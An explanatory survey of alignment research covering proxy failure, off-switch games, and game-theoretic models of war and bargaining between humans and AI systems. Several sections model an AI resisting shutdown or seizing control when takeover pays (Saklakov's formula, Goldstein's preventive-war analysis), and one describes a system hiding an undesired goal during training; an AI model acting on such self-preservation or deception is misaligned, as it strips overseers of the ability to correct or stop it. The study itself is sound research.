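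The earlier example of the restaurant owner's writing assistant is a case of specification gaming, because the people who rated its answers mistakenly rewarded flattery. The assistant could also have learned to please if they had scored every answer correctly, but the honest answer in their examples had always happened to be the pleasing one.

The two problems need different remedies. Better feedback would help with specification gaming but not with goal misgeneralisation, where the feedback was already right and more varied training can help instead. In another of the DeepMind experiments, an agent in a simple grid world collected apples while monsters chased it, and could pick up shields for protection. Agents trained in 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around them. In longer tests, they kept collecting shields at the expense of apples even after they had destroyed all the monsters.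 Agents trained in 100-step episodes met situations without monsters and behaved almost exactly like agents trained in the full 200-step episodes.

That fix depends on someone knowing which situations are missing. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a system has an undesired goal and is capable enough to work out that its designers will penalise it for showing that goal. During training, it would behave like a system that had learned the intended goal. Varied tests could then fail to distinguish the two systems, which is one reason the researchers recommend work on inspecting a network's internal workings.

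### A theorem about what the proxy leaves out

Designers usually give a system a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell asked when pursuing an incomplete proxy leaves people worse off than if the system had done nothing. In their model, a person cares about L features of the world and wants more of each, but resources are limited, so increasing some can mean reducing others. The proxy includes only J of the L features. The machine keeps improving the proxy, without ill will or mistakes.

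A small example shows what happens. Suppose a website has 100 units of attention to divide between revenue, a, and the quality of what people read, b, so that a + b = 100. The principal's true utility is

U = ln a + ln b

where ln is the natural logarithm. Logarithms rise quickly at first and then ever more slowly, so the principal gains a lot from a little of either thing and less from each further unit. The best division is 50 each, which gives U of about 7.8. The designers can measure revenue but not quality, so they tell the machine to maximise a.

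| a (revenue) | b (quality) | U |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 6.8 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.8 |
| 90 | 10 | 6.8 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.6 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | about 0 |
| 99.9999 | 0.0001 | −4.6 |

If the site begins with 10 units on revenue, the machine makes things better for a while. Someone who checked only during that period would conclude that the proxy worked. After the halfway point, each further gain in revenue is worth less than the quality lost to get it, and as b approaches zero, U falls without limit.

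Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this happens for any proxy that omits a feature, under certain conditions. One is compactness, which requires that, for every level of utility, the set of states that are both possible and at least that good be closed and bounded. Loosely, changing the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. In many cases, it is enough that returns diminish and every increase uses resources. If the principal's utility were simply a + b, the condition would fail, and maximising revenue would do no harm because the total would stay at 100.

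The result also requires that an omitted feature can fall far enough. In the example, if a law kept quality from dropping below 10, U could not drop below 6.8, however hard the machine pushed revenue. The proof also assumes that the proxy never changes and that the machine optimises it as far as possible. In practice, companies revise their measures when they see bad results, and a real system may stop well short of the extreme. The proof does not establish how soon the damage begins.

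Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to avoid the loss. If the machine can hold every unmentioned feature constant, any gain in the proxy is a real gain, but this is hard to do when nobody can list the features. Alternatively, the designers can keep changing the proxy. At a = 10, an extra unit of revenue adds about nine times as much utility as an extra unit of quality, so the designers can safely tell the machine to raise revenue, provided that it wastes nothing and they intervene before revenue passes 50. The machine must change the world slowly enough for them to react and must not interfere with their attempts to correct it.

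A proxy can fail by rewarding a useful step towards the real goal, as well as by leaving something out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers a case where this reward is small. Suppose the real goal is worth 100 points, but after reaching it an agent needs about 1,000 steps to get back to where it can try again, so it averages roughly 0.1 points a step. If the proxy gives the agent 5 points for each step it spends at the halfway stage, which has no value in itself, the agent does best by staying there and never reaching the goal. The example depends on the long return trip, but it suggests how a system could come to seek money or influence for their own sake after its designers had rewarded them only as signs of progress.

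### Letting people hold the off switch

The usual remedy for a bad proxy is to switch the machine off and write a better proxy, but as the last section explained, a machine that takes its goal as settled may have a reason to prevent this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed building machines that are uncertain about what people want. They modelled this as an assistance game, in which the AI and the human share the same payoff, but the AI has to learn what it is from the human's behaviour.

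In the off-switch game, a robot can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it act or switches it off. Switching off is worth zero. The human knows whether the action is good for her, but the robot knows only the probability that it is.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it waits, she approves the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot does better by waiting, even though it thinks the action is probably good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad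 for her.

The human's decision helps because it gives the robot information about the action's worth. If lightning switched the robot off half the time regardless of the action's worth, waiting for the lightning would be worth only 1, and the robot would do better to act.

Human judgment is somewhere between perfect and random. If the human in the example makes the right decision with probability q, whether the action is good or bad, waiting for her is worth 6q − 4(1 − q), or 10q − 4. At 90 per cent accuracy, waiting is worth 5, so the robot should consult her. At 60 per cent, waiting is worth 2, the same as acting, and below that the robot should ignore her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same kind of trade-off using a different model of error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. As an example, they say that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool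 should not offer the child an off switch.

The trade-off also depends on how sure the robot is. If it puts the chance of a good result at 95 per cent, acting is worth 9, and waiting is better only if the human is right more than 95 per cent of the time. In this symmetrical example, waiting is always better only if the human is more likely to be right than the robot's own guess. A robot that is completely certain has nothing to learn from her, so it gains nothing by waiting and loses if she might make a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds, in a different model, that when the human has limited rationality, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

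If the robot's confidence is justified, overriding the person serves her best, at least in the model. A robot that is confident and wrong is dangerous because it will treat her objection as one of her mistakes. Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, since it would then be of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that extra uncertainty reduces that value more when the robot has more actions to choose from.

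Even an uncertain robot and a perfectly rational human can have problems if each knows something the other does not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an assistant that helps a user delete files. The user knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy (written for version 1.0) or modern (written for version 2.0). All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth zero.

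| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she has to decide without knowing the type of code. She refuses on version 1.0, because the average of +3 and −5 is negative, and agrees on version 2.0, which gives an expected value of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. They do best if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which raises the expected value to (3 − 1 + 5 + 0) / 4 = 1.75. An assistant that perfectly shares her interests therefore bypasses her half the time.

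Giving people more information can backfire. Garber and colleagues show that in some cases the AI defers to the human less often after she learns more, or after the two gain a limited way to communicate. The problem disappears if the AI can tell her everything it observes, because she can then safely make every decision. Such full communication may be hardest to arrange for the systems that cause the most concern, which could take in far more than anyone has time to read.

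The result also depends heavily on the assumptions that the game has one round, that asking has no drawback, and that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, investigate, and then decide for itself. All these models also start with an AI that aims at the human's payoff. They describe a goal that would make a system accept correction, but assistance games don't explain how to put such a goal into a neural network, and the agent that followed the anti-expert shows that a system can fail to learn the goal its training rewarded.

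### Whose interests?

Critch and Krueger, in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), classify delegation by the number of human principals and the number of AI systems. Single/single delegation has one principal and one system, single/multi has one principal and several systems, multi/single has several principals sharing one system, and multi/multi has several of each. A company can count as a single principal if its members agree closely enough for an AI system to treat them as one person, but Critch and Krueger leave open when that is a fair description.

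Critch and Krueger observe that most technical safety research has concerned the single/single case, in which one person delegates to one AI system, and argue that this case won't last. Once one person can delegate effectively to a powerful system, outsiders will want a share of the control, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. Its creators will also have reasons to sell copies, and rivals will have reasons to build their own. Critch and Krueger call this prediction the multiplicity thesis.

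Critch and Krueger do not claim to know whether people could handle the result by ordinary political means. As a hopeful example, they cite the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which countries signed only 14 years after scientists discovered the harm. They also cite the First World War, when military tactics lagged behind weapons such as the machine gun. They recommend preparing for several principals, and present this as a value judgement rather than a forecast.

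The earlier results are less reassuring when there is more than one principal. Suppose an action is worth +10 to the owner of a system and −10 to everyone else. The system proposes it, the owner approves, and the system goes ahead. Every condition of the off-switch game holds and the game works as intended, yet most people are worse off. It also isn't clear what it would mean for a system to be aligned with humanity as a whole. Critch and Krueger set that difficulty aside and call an unstoppable, world-changing AI system misaligned only if humanity could not survive its deployment. Most people can agree on that standard, but a system that kept everyone alive under the permanent rule of its owners would not count as misaligned.

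*AI enabled coups*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, discusses the risk that a small group uses AI to seize power. Anyone attempting a coup today needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running, and any of them can refuse. If AI systems could do that work, the plotters would need far fewer willing people. The systems could enable a coup simply by obeying the wrong person, even if they never resisted anyone's control.

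A system that always defers to whoever controls it is easy to correct but also easy to misuse. Designers who want it to refuse to help with a coup must give it some standard that its owner cannot override, but if that standard is badly specified or badly learned, the owner may be unable to correct it. Designers could divide control among several people so that no one person could change the system or order it to seize power, though this only helps if those people do not all belong to the same group.

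A commenter on the LessWrong post argues that a group that tried to take over a country with AI would probably make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power for themselves. The group would have to trust the AI to seize power, and could not easily use other people to control it. If the systems then handed over power as instructed, that would be some evidence that they were aligned with the group.

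## If goals conflict, would AI systems and humans fight or bargain?

An AI system whose goals conflict with human interests doesn't necessarily have a reason to attack anyone. People and countries with opposed interests usually settle, because fighting is destructive and either side might lose. The arguments about power-seeking explain, at most, why an AI might want what people have, but not why the two sides would fight over it when they could divide it.

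Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, draws on political science in *Will AI and humanity go to war?* (2025). He assumes that AI and human goals conflict and asks whether the things that usually keep hostile states at peace would also work between people and AI systems. He thinks several of them would not, and that there is a significant chance of war, though he doesn't put a number on it.

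His argument covers AI systems that can plan, anticipate what others will do, and roughly match humans in power. It leaves out much weaker systems because people can simply switch them off, and much stronger ones because they would not need strategy to defeat humans.

### The bargaining range

Goldstein uses a model of war that the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995. Two sides dispute resources worth 1 in total. If they fight, the war destroys a share d of the resources and the winner takes the rest. If the humans' chance of victory is p, war is worth p(1 − d) to them and (1 − p)(1 − d) to the AI.

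The humans will accept any settlement that gives them at least p(1 − d). The AI will accept any settlement that leaves it at least (1 − p)(1 − d), so the humans can get at most 1 minus that amount. Both sides therefore prefer a settlement to war if

p(1 − d) ≤ humans' share ≤ 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)

The two limits differ by d, so the range of acceptable deals is as large as the share that the war would destroy. If p is 0.5 and d is 0.2, war is worth 0.4 to each side, so both do better with any division that gives the humans between 0.4 and 0.6.

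Relative strength shifts the range but does not change its width. If the humans' chance of victory falls to 0.1, the range runs from 0.08 to 0.28. A deal is still possible, but it would be bad for them. The model explains why rational enemies might avoid a war, but it does not show that the resulting peace would be fair or even tolerable.

What either side wants the resources for also makes no difference in the model. If a paperclip maximiser had an even chance of winning a war for all the world's steel, and the war would destroy a fifth of it, the maximiser would do better to accept half the steel without fighting. So conflicting goals are not enough to predict a war. We also need a reason why the two sides would fail to reach a deal they both prefer, or fail to keep it.

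### Disagreement about who would win

The calculation above assumes that both sides agree on p. If each is optimistic about its own chances, their minimum demands can add up to more than there is to share. Suppose the humans think they would win with probability 0.8, and the AI puts that probability at 0.5. If d is 0.2, the humans demand at least 0.64 and the AI at least 0.4, a total of 1.04. In general, no deal is possible if the humans' estimate of their own chance exceeds the AI's estimate of it by more than d/(1 − d), which is 0.25 here.

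Goldstein gives many reasons to expect mistakes about how strong AIs are. Nobody knows how to estimate an AI's chance of winning a war from its score on a multiple-choice test. The fighting might be mostly digital, and there are no earlier wars of that kind to learn from. Biological weapons would not harm machines. Researchers also can't determine an AI's plans by inspecting its neural network, and it may behave unexpectedly in unfamiliar settings.

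He recognises that these reasons show only that the outcome is hard to predict, and two sides that are equally unsure can still agree on the odds. He adds that people and AI systems may analyse the same evidence differently, that each side gains by bluffing, and that many people may assume AI systems will always be docile and so treat their own victory as certain. It is hard to prevent bluffing by asking both sides to be open, because an AI that proved it could shut down a power grid would have to reveal the weakness it had found, which engineers would then repair.

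The formula suggests that if both sides expect a war to destroy half of everything, disagreement about the winner can't rule out a deal by itself, because the gap between their estimates would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. Such disagreement matters most when a side expects the war to do little damage. An AI that is confident of a quick and bloodless takeover is more dangerous than one that is just as confident of winning but expects widespread destruction.

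### When one side is getting stronger

Even if both sides agree on the odds of winning a war, a deal can fail because one of them expects the other to become stronger and ask for more. Goldstein describes this with two rounds of bargaining. A war in the first round decides the outcome of both, whereas after a settlement the two sides bargain again in the second round with whatever strength they then have.

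Suppose there is a pot of 1 in each of two rounds, a war now destroys 0.2 of each pot, and both sides value the two rounds equally. The humans would win a war now with probability 0.8, so fighting now is worth 0.8 × (0.8 + 0.8) = 1.28 to them. If they keep the peace, they can get at most the whole pot in the first round. In the second round, the AI can insist on at least what it would expect to gain by fighting then.

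| AI's chance of winning later | Least the AI will accept later | Most the humans can get from peace | Value to the humans of war now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 1.36 | 1.28 |
| 0.90 | 0.72 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| 0.95 | 0.76 | 1.24 | 1.28 |

The two sides can still find a peaceful deal if the AI's chance of winning will rise to 0.8, but if it will rise to 0.95, the humans do better by attacking while they are ahead.

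War leaves both sides worse off than a deal could. If the humans got 1.4 over the two rounds and the AI got 0.6, both would do better than in a war now, which is worth only 0.32 to the AI. But the AI would have to accept 0.6 in the second round, when it could expect 0.76 from fighting, and the humans have no reason to believe it would accept. This commitment problem arises even though each side knows everything about the other. The humans start this war, although an AI that saw the attack coming might strike first.

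Political scientists call an attack of this kind a preventive war. Goldstein cites Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and some scholars' view that Germany went to war in 1914 to stop Russia from gaining on it. He expects the problem to be worse with AI because developers keep training larger models, which sometimes gain new abilities abruptly, and because AI systems may speed up AI development. Fearon argued in 1996 that rational sides can often bargain their way through a gradual shift in power, so sudden jumps matter most.

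Some deals are unstable because carrying them out shifts power between the two sides. An AI would be weaker in every later negotiation if it agreed to an off switch, and stronger if people allowed it to improve itself. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise, since letting an AI improve a little also lets it gain a little power. *Conflict*, a section of an AI safety textbook, lists a related obstacle called issue indivisibility, where the two sides can't split the thing they want. An off switch could be an example, because one that works half the time would probably satisfy neither side.

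People have one advantage over the declining powers of the past because they build AI systems and could in principle limit how fast those systems improve, as Goldstein recommends. Sparta feared the growth of Athens but had no such control over it. In practice, rival companies and governments make these decisions, and each may prefer to keep going.

### Keeping a war limited

Wars between states often stop short of all-out destruction, but Goldstein doubts that a war between humans and AI systems would. He models each side's choice between limited and unlimited war as a stag hunt, also called an assurance game. If both sides hold back, each gets a payoff of 0.4. If both fight without limits, each gets 0.1. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3.

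Each side wants to do what the other does, whether that is holding back or fighting without limits. With these numbers, holding back makes sense for a side only if it thinks its enemy is at least 50% likely to do the same. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies reach this confidence through focal points, which are limits so obvious that each side expects the other to notice and respect them. Examples are a coastline, a national border, or the line between nuclear weapons and all others.

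Focal points usually need some symmetry between the two sides. One army spares the other's cities partly because it has cities of its own to lose. AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory. Their data centres may be in human cities, where people could not bomb them without killing other people. The two sides would also have no equivalent of the Geneva Conventions and no earlier wars with each other to learn from.

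Goldstein suggests creating the missing symmetry. People could give AI systems a territory, perhaps in Antarctica, or publish a list that matches each human city with a cluster of computers they would destroy if AI systems destroyed that city. The physicist Leo Szilard proposed a similar list for nuclear war in 1955. The idea may be plausible, since an AI would presumably value its computers, but it assumes that the AI could not copy itself elsewhere. The lack of a focal point also explains why a war would spread, not why it would begin.

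### A prisoner's dilemma under current law

The bargaining model leaves out the law, which Goldstein and Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, add in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026). They argue that today's law pushes humans and AI systems towards conflict because an AI is the property of the company that made it. The company may delete or retrain the AI at will, and has good reason to, because an AI whose goals overlap with the company's by 40 per cent is worth much less to it than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. The company gets the benefit of the replacement, but everyone who might help enforce its decision shares the risk that the AI will retaliate.

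In their model, each side can either ignore the other or attack it, which means trying to disempower it permanently. Human attacks include shutting an AI down or retraining it, which a software company would regard as routine maintenance. The payoffs are as follows.

| | AI attacks | AI ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans ignore | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

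If the AI attacks, the humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring it. If the AI ignores them, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring it. The AI faces the same choice, so each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Each therefore ends up with 1,000, when both would have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The model depends on how the outcomes are ranked, not on the exact numbers. The ranking assumes that attacking a peaceful opponent is better than peace, and that attacking is better than being caught defending. Salib and Goldstein call these assumptions reasonable. They accept that the situation could instead be modeled as an assurance game or a game of chicken, and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest of these problems to solve. The hardest case is a sensible one for testing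 a remedy, but it is weaker support for their claim that conflict is the default, because the situation is not a prisoner's dilemma unless a surprise attack is better than peace.

### Rights as a remedy

Salib and Goldstein argue that forbidding AI systems to harm people, and punishing those that do, would not deter an AI that already expects its owner to delete it, because punishment could not make it worse off.

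They also reject giving AI systems only basic protections, such as a right not to be deleted. In their example, such a right transfers 1,500 from the humans to an AI that obeys, which is more than the 1,000 the AI would get by fighting. The humans keep 3,500, which is more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. This arrangement is only narrowly stable. If a successful surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer would both satisfy the AI and leave the humans with more than 3,000. People would also find it hard to promise convincingly that they would keep honouring a right when whatever the AI gains from it is their loss.

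Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm done to them, which corporations already have. A contract not to destroy each other would be useless, because a court could not enforce it after the fact. But in an ordinary contract, people might give an AI some computing time to use for its own purposes in return for a cancer treatment. Each side values what it gets more than what it gives up, so both become richer with every exchange, and a side that attacks loses all future exchanges. Property rights would let the AI keep what it earns. Salib and Goldstein think political rights, such as a vote, are probably unnecessary.

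Suppose that future trade adds 3,000 to what each side gets from peace, raising it to 6,000. A surprise attack is still worth 5,000, so neither side now wants to attack a peaceful partner. But a side that expects to be attacked still prefers to attack. Trade has turned the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which peace and war are both stable and the outcome depends on trust. With these numbers, a side will hold back only if it thinks the other is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same. Larger gains from trade reduce the trust required. If trade adds 7,000 instead, the threshold falls to about 17 per cent.

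Both sides must gain from peace for it to hold, and human dependence on AI gives only the humans a reason to keep it. Suppose that AI systems run the payment networks and hospitals, so attacking them would be worth only 2,500 to the humans, while the AI systems could manage well without people. The humans would then prefer peace if the AI systems were peaceful, but the AI systems would still do better to attack whatever the humans did. Knowing this, the humans would attack too.

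Salib and Goldstein point out that countries that depend on each other economically are less likely to go to war. Britain and Germany, however, were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

### The risk of being shut down

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, approaches the problem from the AI's side and derives a condition for peace. An AI earns a reward of 1 at every step for as long as it runs. Humans shut it down with probability s at each step. It can put up with this, or it can pay a one-off cost C to take control, lose one step's reward, and run safely forever after. Later rewards count for less, as set by the discount factor γ. The gain from taking control is

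Δ = −C + γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − s))

The middle term is the value of running forever from the next step onwards, and the last is the value of continuing under human control. For a patient AI with γ at 0.99 and a shutdown risk of 1 per cent a step, these are 99 and about 50.25, so it gains by taking over if the cost is below about 48.75 steps' worth of reward. If γ is 0.9 and the risk is 10 per cent, the limit is about 3.7. An AI with γ at 0.5 would not gain by taking over, even with a 50 per cent risk of shutdown and zero cost.

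Saklakov then adds a human authority that knows Δ and can either trust the AI or shut it down first. Peace can be stable only if Δ is negative, meaning the AI would be worse off taking over. If Δ is zero or more, the humans expect betrayal and shut the AI down first. A negative Δ doesn't guarantee peace, because the humans also have to know that it is negative, and Saklakov warns that checking this for a complex system could be computationally intractable.

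He concludes that the only reliable solution is to give the AI values that make confrontation unattractive, but his own formula allows another. If s is zero, Δ equals −C − 1, which is always negative, so an AI with no concern for people would leave them alone once it was sure they would never switch it off. This is because the AI in his model gains only safety from victory. In Salib and Goldstein's model, the winner also takes the loser's resources, so a promise not to delete the AI is much less effective. The two models therefore differ on whether reassurance would work, which depends on whether an AI would fight mainly to protect itself or mainly to gain resources.

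Saklakov also assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If a failed attempt led to immediate shutdown, the patient AI in the example would need about a 51 per cent chance of success before it would try, even if the attempt itself caused it no losses. A system of roughly human-level power would find that hard to reach, and his results fit much stronger systems better.

### Should people surrender first?

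The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig also treats the situation as an assurance game, according to *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (Mossakowski and Grass, 2026). He argues that for a time, humanity and an advanced AI could each destroy the other, and fear might lead them to war even if both meant well. He thinks humanity's best option is to surrender before a war starts, provided that the likelihood of the AI having cooperative motives is above a fairly moderate threshold.

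Suppose peace is worth 6 to each side, a one-sided victory 5, mutual war 1 and defeat 0. If people disarm first, a cooperative AI chooses peace, because 6 is more than 5, and a hostile one destroys them. Disarming is worth 6 times the probability that the AI is cooperative. If the alternative is mutual war, people should disarm when that probability is above one in six. If they could win with a surprise attack, they should disarm only when it is above five in six. The argument for disarming therefore depends on how strong the evidence is that people could not win, and they could not undo the decision if they were wrong.

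Mossakowski and Grass object that the model gives people one turn and only two options, attack or surrender, when in reality they could show over time that they are willing to cooperate. They suggest other kinds of equilibrium, such as the Berge equilibrium, in which each player chooses what is best for the other. Mutual peace in Salib and Goldstein's matrix meets this condition. But a party that wants the best for its opponent no longer has goals that conflict with its opponent's, so the idea assumes the conflict is already resolved. Mossakowski and Grass concede that current AI development does not meet the conditions for a Berge equilibrium, since even developers can't see clearly what an AI system values.

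Their other, less demanding suggestion is a correlated equilibrium, in which both players act on a shared signal, as drivers do at a traffic light, and neither gains by ignoring it if the other obeys. A publicly negotiated constitution might serve as such a signal between people and AI systems. This could be enough in an assurance game, where each side already wants to hold back if the other will, but it would fail in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side would do better to ignore the signal.

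### An AI that doesn't need a deal

All these models become less reassuring as the AI gets stronger. Suppose it would win a war with probability 0.99 and the war would destroy only 1 per cent of the resources. A bargaining range still exists, but people can get at most about 2 per cent, because the AI can expect about 98 per cent from fighting. That might be enough to keep everyone alive, but the AI would set the terms. If it could eliminate people without risk or loss of resources, there would be no bargaining range. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a system far beyond human ability, so on their view bargaining would be possible only briefly, if at all.

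Salib and Goldstein accept that a sufficiently powerful AI might need nothing from people, but they think systems of intermediate power will be typical in the short and medium term. They also argue that people could remain useful to AI systems that surpass them at everything, because of comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour an AI can write 1,000 lines of code or inspect 10 power lines, while a person can write 1 line of code or inspect 1 power line. The AI gives up 100 lines of code for each inspection it does, while the person gives up only 1. If the AI gives the person 20 lines of code for each inspection, both of them gain.

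The arithmetic of comparative advantage is right, but it assumes that the AI's time is scarce. If an AI could build another machine to inspect power lines for less than it costs to feed a person, it would have no reason to hire someone to do it. Comparative advantage also shows only that trade is better than no trade. For peace to hold, the gains from trade must be greater than what the AI could get by taking the land and energy that people use.

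### Who are the two sides?

Each of these models has two players, humanity and AI, although there are many people and may be many AI systems. Salib and Goldstein defend this as standard practice in models of war, which treat whole nations as single players. They add that it might be accurate, because the first human-level AI could run as millions of copies with identical goals, which would in effect be one decision-maker if they coordinated.

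In his own paper, Goldstein describes how AI systems might learn to act together even if they were not identical. They could start by going on strike at the companies that use them, then pool money and protect one another, and eventually form something like a government. He also thinks a civil war could break out without such a government, much as an ethnic group with few rights may rebel within an existing state, and he considers weak states especially vulnerable. He presents these as possibilities and does not estimate how likely they are.

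One way to prevent AI systems from acting together is to build them on varied designs, which makes it hard for them to coordinate. Goldstein recalls Schelling's example of a man with six bullets who holds off a mob of twenty because no one wants to go first. But division also makes peace harder, since a deal with one AI system doesn't bind the rest, and competition among AI systems may do other kinds of damage. Humans are divided too, and Saklakov points out that rival groups might bid for an AI's loyalty, which could give it a new reason to fight.

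### Would rights speed up the shift of power?

Giving AIs legal rights could remedy one cause of war but make another worse. An AI that can own property can buy more computers, pay people to work for it, and grow stronger. In the two-round example, if legal rights raised the AI's later chance of victory from 0.8 to 0.95, they would turn a stable peace into a preventive war.

Salib and Goldstein reply that they expect any effect the rights have to be beneficial. They also think that rights make AI systems easier to govern, because an AI with property has something to lose. The law could then punish it for violence, fraud or gathering too much power, as it punishes corporations. Their case requires that police, judges and officials mostly go on enforcing the law, so that each side can predict how the other will behave, even if the law couldn't physically stop an AI.

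The example supports part of this reply. At 0.95, the humans get only 0.04 more from war than from peace, so if trade added 0.05 to what they get from peace, they would prefer peace again. But war's advantage grows if the AI becomes stronger or if people expect to lose little by fighting, and the AI's owners would have to give up the most when it gained rights. Fines and confiscation would deter an AI only while people were strong enough to impose them.

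## Can competition among AI systems cause a catastrophe that none of them seeks?

In the bargaining models, people and AI systems want the same resources and may fight over them. Other researchers describe catastrophes in which no person or AI system sets out to defeat another. In these scenarios, companies and governments use AI to compete with each other and together cause an outcome that none of them would have chosen.

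### Structural causes

Writers on AI policy used to sort its risks into misuse, where someone uses AI to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that this leaves out what social scientists call structure, the incentives and surroundings in which people make decisions. Their example is the European railway system before the First World War. Its interlocking timetables forced armies to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. One prominent view is that this helped to start and widen the war. Historians still dispute this, but if it is right, the railways did great harm while working as intended.

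Zwetsloot and Dafoe tell these causes apart by asking what would have happened if one person had behaved differently. Stopping a malicious user or making an engineer more careful could greatly reduce the risk of misuse or an accident. When the cause is structural, changing one person's behavior leaves the risk about the same, because someone else in the same position would probably do much the same thing. They suggest that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off.

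*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines structural causes as incentives that make even competent, well-meaning people more likely to do something harmful. It recommends treating structure as a way of looking at any risk rather than as a separate category of risk. On this view, it makes little sense to ask what percentage of AI risk is structural.

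A 2018 crash shows why the categories overlap. A self-driving Uber car hit and killed a pedestrian, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected her early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

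One reader of the *Clarifications* post objected to calling this simply an accident, since the engineers must have realised that they were probably making the car less safe. The word "structural" can also mislead. Rohin Shah wrote in a comment on the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* that the word suggests to him that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. But the engineers' incentives don't excuse them, even if they explain what the engineers did. The law has categories such as recklessness and negligence for harm that people risked without intending it.

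AI can also change people's incentives. Nuclear deterrence depends on each state being able to retaliate after an attack. If AI made it much easier to track submarines and mobile missiles, a state that feared losing its weapons might escalate first in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself. AI would then have made nuclear war more likely without taking part in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe offer this as an illustration and say its plausibility remains to be seen.

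### Why a firm would drop human review

Suppose two banks use AI to decide on loans, and each can pay staff to check the decisions before they take effect. Checking catches mistakes, but it costs money and keeps customers waiting. The payoffs to the two banks are as follows.

| | Firm B keeps review | Firm B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A keeps review | 3 each | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| Firm A drops review | A gets 4, B gets 1 | 2 each |

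If B keeps human review, A gets 4 by dropping its own and 3 by keeping it. If B drops review, A gets 2 by dropping it too and 1 by keeping it. So A does better without review whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both drop it and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had kept it.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like Salib and Goldstein's game between humans and AI, but here both players are firms run by people. The firms would drop review whatever goals the AI systems had, even if the systems did exactly what their owners asked. The table also leaves out the customers, so society could lose more than the two firms do.

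Suppose A's managers are unusually conscientious and keep the reviewers anyway. A gets 1, B gets 4, and B's decisions still go out unchecked. If the market rewards profit, A will probably lose business to B, or its owners will find other managers. A penalty of 1.5 for any firm that drops review would be more effective. A firm that dropped review would then get 2.5 if the other kept it and 0.5 if the other also dropped it, and in both cases it would do better by keeping review.

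Governments can impose such penalties through regulation and liability law. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think the biggest practical obstacle within a country is that regulators lack resources and expertise. The problem is harder between countries because no authority stands above them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who expected his country to adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from "operating at machine speed".

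The payoffs in the table are based on the assumption that a firm gains by dropping review while its rival keeps it. If mistakes drove customers away, so that this firm got 2.5 instead of 4, each firm would prefer to keep review as long as the other did. That would be an assurance game, in which the firms could settle on both keeping review or both dropping it. Real firms could be in either game, depending on how quickly mistakes come to light and who bears the consequences, so competition doesn't always lead to less oversight.

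### The production web

The game explains why firms might give up one safeguard. Andrew Critch, who later developed the classification of AI risks with Russell, described how the same pressure might end in human extinction. He illustrates this in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) with a story about what he calls the production web.

Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Technology companies use it to build management assistants that analyse a business's money, work and staff relations and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff without them. Companies that don't automate much of their decision-making begin to fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at various levels, sometimes including chief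 executives.

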